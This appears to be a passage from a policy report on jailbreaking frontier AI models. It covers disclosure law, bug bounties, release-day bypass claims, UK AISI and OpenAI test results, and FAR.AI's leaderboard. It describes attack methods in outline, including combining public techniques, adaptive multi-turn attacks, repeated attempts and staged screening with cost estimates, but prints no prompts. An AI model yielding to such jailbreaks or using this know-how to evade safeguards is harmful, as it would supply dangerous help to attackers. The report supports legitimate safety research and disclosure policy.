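Code-hosting sites could remove jailbreak tools, but their rules mostly protect dual-use research. GitHub, the largest such site, revised its rules in 2021 after security researchers protested its removal of a working exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft owns GitHub, which made the removal look self-interested. The revised rules allow dual-use security tools and exploit research, but forbid using the site to support ongoing attacks or deliver malware. GitHub reserves the right to restrict dual-use material in rare cases of widespread abuse. A general-purpose jailbreak tool fits fairly comfortably within these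 rules. A ban would also remove the tools that defenders use, and other sites could still host copies.

AI companies have more power over their own customers. Their terms of service generally forbid trying to get harmful output, and they can close the accounts of people who do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research. The threat probably most deters the people who are least likely to do harm, because an academic who works under their own name may lose access to the systems they study, while a criminal can open another account under a false name.

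Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products) gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Many companies' policies discouraged outside research.

Computer-misuse laws don't clearly cover jailbreaking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both punish unauthorised access to computers, but a jailbreaker usually has a valid account and types text into the box the company provides. It is uncertain whether breaking the terms of service makes that access unauthorised. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It was also written for security flaws, so it is less clear whether it covers research into harmful answers.

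US copyright law forbids circumventing technical locks on protected works, with exemptions that officials review every three years. In 2024 they rejected an exemption for research on generative AI, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law. That reasoning also suggests that copyright law may be of little use against people who publish jailbreaks.

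Both bodies of law may change. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the rules for security research, reported in September that a clause to reform the British act was under consideration and that four of the US copyright exemptions were up for renewal.

A court can sometimes order a publisher to take material down. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reports that a judge ordered the removal of an iPhone exploit after a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. An AI developer has no comparable claim against an outsider who built a jailbreak from public ideas. It would have a stronger case against someone who published after signing a confidentiality agreement, which may be one reason some researchers won't sign one.

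Legal safe harbours have the opposite effect because they protect people who test in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard version for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. A bank that builds a chatbot on a commercial model could therefore authorise tests of the chatbot, but not of the developer's model.

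The largest developers have preferred closer control. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI vets and selects a network of outside red-teamers and decides who gets each job, and that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. This gives OpenAI advice from people it trusts but doesn't protect someone outside the network who happens to find a jailbreak.

A safe harbour could slow the spread of working jailbreaks, though it would not stop anyone from publishing them. Someone who finds one and doesn't fear a ban or a lawsuit has less reason to stay anonymous and more reason to tell the developer first.

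### Bounties and private reporting

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the developer time to fix it, and then publishes. A bug bounty adds a payment. Together they are the most promising way to slow the spread of jailbreaks, because they offer finders some of the credit or money they would otherwise get by publishing at once. But the main bounties for jailbreaks leave out the final step, publication.

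Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version of the model with its current classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to discuss any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they took part.

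OpenAI has a similar private bounty for biological jailbreaks, which also requires an NDA. In July 2026 it made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its public programme for safety flaws, opened in March 2026, covers problems such as prompt injection against AI agents but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, but many jailbreaks would not meet that condition.

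Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. After the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

| Programme | What it accepts | Reward | Publication after a fix |
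|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks | None | Allowed, with timing coordinated with Anthropic |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks himself. They say that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, that those who do usually require reporters to keep quiet, and that developers grade the severity of reports by criteria they don't publish. A developer that boasts of its model's resistance to jailbreaks has a motive to understate their severity.

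In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer, and no assurance of a response.

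They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. That is plausible, but SpaceXAI's silence doesn't show it, because an understaffed or disorganised safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

They write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty programme, or won't sign the NDA, has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. This looks too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes an open form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. The page is undated, so the form may have appeared after the essay. Their claim still holds for developers that offer nothing similar.

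Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are harder to handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers the company's own computer systems, asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a jailbreak bounty's NDA would allow this. A researcher could collect a reward from one company and then be unable to warn the others.

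They want developers to make four changes soon:

- narrow the NDAs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria for severity, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year round, for cyberattack as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
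- share jailbreak data and fixes with one another regularly.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive and grade jailbreak reports, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited period of secrecy while the developers work on fixes. It would then help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund developers support, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988.

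Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, protections for researchers and a clearinghouse to send each report to everyone it affects. A group of universities has since built a first version of the form, called FLARE-AI. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes it as a demonstration that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. FLARE-AI can't serve as the clearinghouse until the major developers take part.

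These proposals would delay publication and make it less detailed, but they would not end it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. The proposals would win over people who find jailbreaks and want credit, payment or to have the flaw fixed quickly. A clearinghouse would have little to offer someone who thinks the safeguards shouldn't exist, or a criminal who can make more money by selling the technique.

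### How far the comparison with software goes

Software researchers spent decades arguing over whether to publish exploits. Those in favour said companies ignored private reports until publication forced them to act. The companies replied that publication helped attackers before customers could install a fix. The usual compromise became a limited delay. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

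For software, Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It cites this view, and the US government's agreement with it, in explaining why Fable 5 should be able to find some vulnerabilities. By that reasoning, Anthropic should eventually let bounty participants publish at least an outline of biological jailbreaks that it has fixed, but its NDA doesn't give them the right to do so.

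Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that software companies have also begun to attach NDAs to their bounties, which has dismayed many researchers. They warn that people who find vulnerabilities may publish them anyway if they feel cheated or threatened, and cite an independent researcher who recently disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities in public. The software precedent is therefore less settled than it can seem.

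Jailbreaks differ most from software flaws in how they can be fixed. A software flaw usually has an identifiable cause, and once the maker corrects it, the old exploit stops working on updated machines. A jailbreak may rely on something the model needs for ordinary work, such as its ability to follow instructions or play a role. The developer can make the attack less likely to succeed without removing that ability, but a description published after a waiting period may still help someone build a working version. Software patches can also be incomplete, as Jahnke's Ruby chains show, but incomplete fixes are the norm for jailbreaks.

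Publishing a jailbreak also helps the people at risk less than publishing a software flaw does. People who learn of a software flaw can install the update or switch off the affected program, but a member of the public can do nothing about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, and usually doesn't use the model. Businesses that build on the model, however, can add filters or change supplier.

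Jailbreaks are in one respect easier to deal with than software flaws, because the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every customer at once, whereas many computers remain unpatched for months after a software update. A short delay before publication might therefore be enough when a jailbreak affects a single company's model. Choosing a delay is harder when a technique works on many companies' models, because the slowest company to respond could hold up publication or remain exposed after it. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) raised the question of how long a bounty programme's disclosure window should be when a universal jailbreak affects everyone who uses the model through its programming interface.

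### Should publication be restricted?

The case for restriction is strongest for complete, working prompts. An unskilled attacker can paste one without having to find a jailbreak, and the harm from an answer about a biological weapon might be irreversible. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks reflects this concern by rating techniques higher if they are already public. Delaying the spread of a prompt is useful even if the underlying mechanism still works, because the developer can use the time to train classifiers on variations.

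Researchers can also inform the public without publishing the attack. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted report before publishing a redacted one, and will give the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers on request. Customers could still learn from the public version which models were weak, which puts pressure on the models' developers.

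One argument against restriction is that if only developers and people they approve can see the evidence, a company can understate a problem and outsiders will struggle to contradict it. Granting access by reputation also favours established groups and might exclude students and small companies, though small companies deploy models too and need to test them. Meanwhile, attackers can keep trading techniques in private, so a rule that only honest researchers obey could leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

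The value of keeping a jailbreak technique secret depends largely on how soon someone else would find it. Secrecy delays attackers little when safeguards are weak. In Timm and colleagues' tests, random combinations of public techniques broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker could do the same without any new paper. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted even an expert's combinations. A working universal jailbreak for either would be rarer, and publishing it would help attackers more because these models are also more capable than most. It makes sense to withhold such a prompt while the developer works on a fix, but this is a poor reason to restrict general test software or papers about techniques already in wide use.

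## How soon after release have safeguards been bypassed?

The case for keeping a jailbreak secret depends partly on how long someone else would need to find another. Skilled testers have needed only hours for some well-defended models, usually before release, when developers let outside experts attack a new model. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in the test versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

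The evidence from release day is much weaker. It is mostly screenshots and social media posts, which rarely show whether a technique works more than once.

### Claims made on release day

Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on the day they came out in August 2025. The claim is plausible, but it would be a modest achievement, because the models are open-weight and he had only their refusal training to get past.

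Claude Fable 5 was a harder target because Anthropic runs separate classifiers around it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker, again Pliny, claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts shortly after its June 2026 launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. VPNCentral adds that a classifier can still block the answer even when a prompt gets past the model's refusal.

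A screenshot can't settle a dispute like this because it shows, at most, that a model gave a particular answer once. It doesn't show how many attempts came before, whether the answer is correct, whether the same prompt would work again, or whether the technique works on other requests.

The developer may also never have meant to block the answer. Anthropic later published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, and outsiders can check a screenshot against it. But Anthropic wrote the list and has an interest in the outcome, so its denial isn't independent evidence either.

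### Reports from outside testers

Companies that sell security testing also publish reports on new models. These usually contain more detail than a screenshot, but they double as advertising. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* warns businesses not to trust user input, tells them to run their own red-team tests, and explains how to do so with Promptfoo's software.

OpenAI's own figures support Promptfoo. As Promptfoo points out, OpenAI reported a score of 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant on StrongReject, a jailbreak test in which 1 is a perfect score, and 0.878 for its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant. If the scores are shares of prompts that the model handled safely, the failure rate rose about fivefold. OpenAI acknowledged a regression in some cases. A developer has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so this is better evidence than Promptfoo's word alone. 0DIN's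 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 have no such confirmation from the developer.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, the month of Fable 5's release. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, making hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall figures suggested.

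This is good evidence that automated tools could get some harmful answers from Fable 5 within weeks of its release, but weaker evidence of a universal jailbreak, because the tool may have used a different jailbreak for each request.

### How much expert effort a bypass takes

UK AISI, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. In the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort. The finished attacks worked about equally well on both systems.

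The 40-fold difference is real progress, but it isn't a general rate of improvement, because it comes from only two systems and concerns biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. UK AISI says that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of request one measures.

In its later tests, some recent systems could be bypassed with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The difference usually depended on how much work the company had put into its defences and which of its systems it chose to protect most strongly.

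On one model, experts took much longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. UK AISI gives two reasons: a developer may build a monitor that covers only one kind of harm, and requests with few innocent uses are easier to block. Protection was uneven even within a single category, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

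Open-weight models fell about as quickly as the worst-defended closed ones.

UK AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. Using results from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. A new model may therefore be no safer than the last one unless its developer also improves the safeguards.

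UK AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023 and found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards it tested. The severity of those weaknesses is harder to judge, because the 40-fold comparison measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. UK AISI set a stricter standard for its comparisons across providers and types of request, requiring the jailbroken model to be nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

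### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, covers the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. It reports that UK AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. It also worked over several turns in agentic settings, where the model uses tools to carry out a task. UK AISI reported the result itself as well, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

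OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI to retest had a configuration problem. The institute therefore couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked, though OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before release.

Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. In biology tests, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. Neither result shows whether the final version would have blocked UK AISI's jailbreak.

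UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to that point, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agentic tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking, whereas some jailbreaks get an answer only by making the model less competent.

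Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. The repeated rounds of testing support that expectation, because each set of fixes failed to prevent another universal jailbreak.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of work by a single A100, an Nvidia GPU common in AI. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can involve hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools. The table shows how many tasks the model completed.

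| Test condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. Even the original safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of what an attacker could otherwise have done with it. The improved safeguards stopped the rest, but the 0% applies only to that one attack. UK AISI's results show that experts could still find others, despite a search on this scale.

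Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month from 3 June. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

### Has the pattern held since?

Bypassing the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could be more dangerous than bypassing those of earlier models. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

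OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. OpenAI guarded against one form of this bias by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate Astra's training data.

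OpenAI's own testers still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. But cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports, and systematic variations on established attacks, produced no successful exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. This suggests that OpenAI's fixes kept working against known attacks, even though they didn't stop testers from finding new ones.

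Four private organisations tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging but not directly comparable with the GPT-5.6 tests. A technique passed the first screening for GPT-5.6 if it produced prohibited answers to several requests, whereas Astra's testers had to show that a technique unlocked more prohibited behaviour, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model retained. Astra's testers may also have had less inside information. GPT-5.6's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, but for Astra OpenAI mentions only feedback on what each stage of the safeguards had blocked.

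The Astra card does not list UK AISI among its jailbreak testers. Its contents list includes the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning, but these don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. The card therefore can't show whether UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, would have failed to jailbreak Astra.

GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in both new models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models would refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly mitigated the problem. As with GPT-5.2, a newer model was not necessarily more resistant.

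SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly outside testing can expose a weakness in safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early versions of the model on 26 October. In one test, it asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

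SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied new versions. The updated model refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers. Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout. The test measured ordinary refusals, so it doesn't show how soon a jailbreak would succeed. However, it shows that the model's own refusals can almost disappear on a dangerous task from one version to the next, leaving only the classifiers to block requests. SecureBio argues that both layers matter because a jailbreak could get past the classifiers.

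Anthropic also released new models that autumn. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the same arrangement as for the original pair. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. Results for OpenAI's models can't show how well Fable 5.2 resists attack, because UK AISI found large differences between providers. Results for the original Fable 5 are also a poor guide, because safeguards can improve or weaken between versions.

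So the pattern has held only in part. OpenAI's testers kept finding new jailbreaks in Astra, and OpenAI reported weaker resistance in GPT-6.2. But the evidence for the strongest form of the pattern, in which government experts find a universal jailbreak within hours, comes from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

The table lists the main cases by the model's release date. It leaves out UK AISI's 40-fold comparison, which doesn't name the models.

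| Model | Who tested it, and when | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, August 2025 | Pliny, on release day | Claimed to have "liberated" the models | Weak, and there were only refusals to get past |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Promptfoo, after release | Weaknesses in the model's safety | Moderate, since OpenAI's figures partly agree |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI, before release | Universal cyber jailbreak in six expert hours | Strong, but UK AISI couldn't check the fix |
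| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny, shortly after release | Claimed a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed | Weak |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0DIN, after release | At least 11 working jailbreaks | Moderate, but they may be narrow |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI, before release | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Strong |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, before release | New jailbreaks, followed by new protections | Moderate, since OpenAI tested its own model |
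| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Moderate, since only OpenAI reports it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio, before release | Refusals nearly absent in an early version, then restored | Strong on refusals, but not a jailbreak test |

### Why hours of work and days since release differ

The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work on a version that the public couldn't yet use, so the six hours don't measure time since release. The experts might have done that work in one day or spread it over several.

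A count of days since release has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show how many people were trying. If 1,000 people each spent half an hour attacking a new model on its first day, they would spend 500 hours in total, more than 80 times what UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5. Most of them would be much less skilled than UK AISI's team, but one success would be enough for a headline. A jailbreak that appears on release day may also rely on a technique that its author spent months developing on older models.

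Public claims are also a biased sample. People post their successes and rarely mention failed attempts, so there would be little public record of a model that resisted thousands of attacks on its first day. Planned tests are less prone to this bias because the testers choose the model before they know the result, but developers still decide what goes into their system cards.

Testers' times are hard to apply to outsiders because early access gives testers extra help. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI notes that real attackers don't get this feedback. OpenAI can also suspend a customer's account after repeated attempts to get prohibited help. It says that many of its regular private testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch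 to the next. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer than UK AISI did, and a novice much longer, but outsiders can keep attacking for as long as the model is on sale.

These differences help explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, although UK AISI had found them in every round of testing before launch. Timm and colleagues mostly recombined published techniques, whereas UK AISI could adjust its attacks while watching the safeguards respond. OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had found before it released the model.

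## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured, and how much do models differ?

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, which depends as much on the test as on the model. In an extreme case, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, while FAR.AI found none.

### What an attack success rate depends on

An average jailbreak success rate can hide which kinds of request the model answered. Swearing on request raises the rate as much as helping with nerve agents, though it is a much smaller problem. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models and found that single prompts succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

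The form of the attack matters as much. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, then attacked it in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates in the conversations than against single prompts, so the two tests probably differ in more than length. Switching on reasoning also lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in the conversations by about 45 percentage points.

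A jailbreak success rate means little without the number of attempts, since repetition raised Best-of-N's rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from under 1% to 78%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes single-attempt success rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who keeps trying could have a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

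Attackers also differ greatly in skill. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) ever succeeded.

A model could get a perfect score on all these tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would. An open-weight model's score therefore reflects only its refusal training, while a commercial model's score can also reflect other safeguards in the developer's service.

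### How a lenient judge counts useless answers

Some early judges checked only for refusals, so they would count a vague paragraph about chemistry as a success even if the attacker learned nothing from it.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, was an influential correction. Its judge also scores how specific and convincing a reply is, so a vague answer earns little credit even if it contains no refusal. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Souly and colleagues found many published attacks drew replies that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary questions. HarmBench made a similar change the same year as StrongREJECT, with a classifier trained to recognise actually harmful replies.

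A jailbroken reply can be convincing but wrong. Zhu and colleagues also cite 2025 research which found that many such replies were invented and posed no real threat. A judge without expert knowledge may not notice this, and testing the answers properly could require dangerous experiments.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, is one of the clearest comparisons between companies because it used the same attacks on each company's model. Timm and colleagues built the attacks from their library of 67 techniques. Some techniques present the harmful request, others make the attack more persuasive or harder to detect, and a few continue the conversation after the model's first reply. The team tested 1,000 random combinations, to represent an attacker with a tool but no expertise, and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

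The test set had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a plainly harmful aim. The other half were technical requests that stated no aim, but reviewers thought they had little legitimate use however they were worded.

Running every combination on every request for four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least four. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first stage needs few attempts and discards few effective combinations. If successes are independent, a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works on 20% has about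 a 6% chance.

Without any jailbreak, the four models looked almost equally safe. Given ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. Under attack, they differed sharply. The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of each random find |
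|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound of about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound of about $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Expertise mostly made the attacks more efficient. On the two weaker models, the expert's combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

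Newer versions of a model weren't always more resistant to jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or larger number in each of the other domains.

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the full report doesn't support this for biology.

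Filters probably explain part of the difference between domains. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests in plain words, Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biological ones before the model wrote anything, and Grok's blocked about four-fifths. Neither blocked any cyber requests. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked most biological and cyber requests but few of the others, so the model itself must usually have refused the requests about chemical weapons and explosives.

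The leaderboard included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often each service refuses them. This matters most for Fable 5, whose classifiers Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that are probably harmless.

### The leaderboard's judges

Three automated judges scored each reply. The first assessed whether the model complied, the second whether the reply addressed the request, and the third how many of the expected harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three.

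The FAR.AI team then labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts jailbreaks, the opposite of the early judges' error. Timm and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, which is reasonable because the same judges scored every model and the miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar.

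The misses could matter more when comparing domains. The judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If they missed a third of every technique's successes in biology, a technique that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold. But the absence of universal jailbreaks is still weaker evidence of resistance in biology than in cyber.

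Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the results for the two strongest models. The team also checked 100 replies from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is simply what Timm and colleagues spent on random search against the model, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. They therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak:

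cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

In this estimate, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to be fairly confident that a technique is universal. If 5% of candidates survived the first step, the average would be 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 attempts per candidate instead of 103. The attacker has to try more candidates when working ones are rare or are close copies of one another.

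By this method, a first universal jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Without the eight-request screen, it would cost $719 to $954 for Grok and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The simple average is much lower for some domains, such as cyber on Grok, where it is $24 instead of $206.

The ranking of models is much more stable than the estimated costs. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

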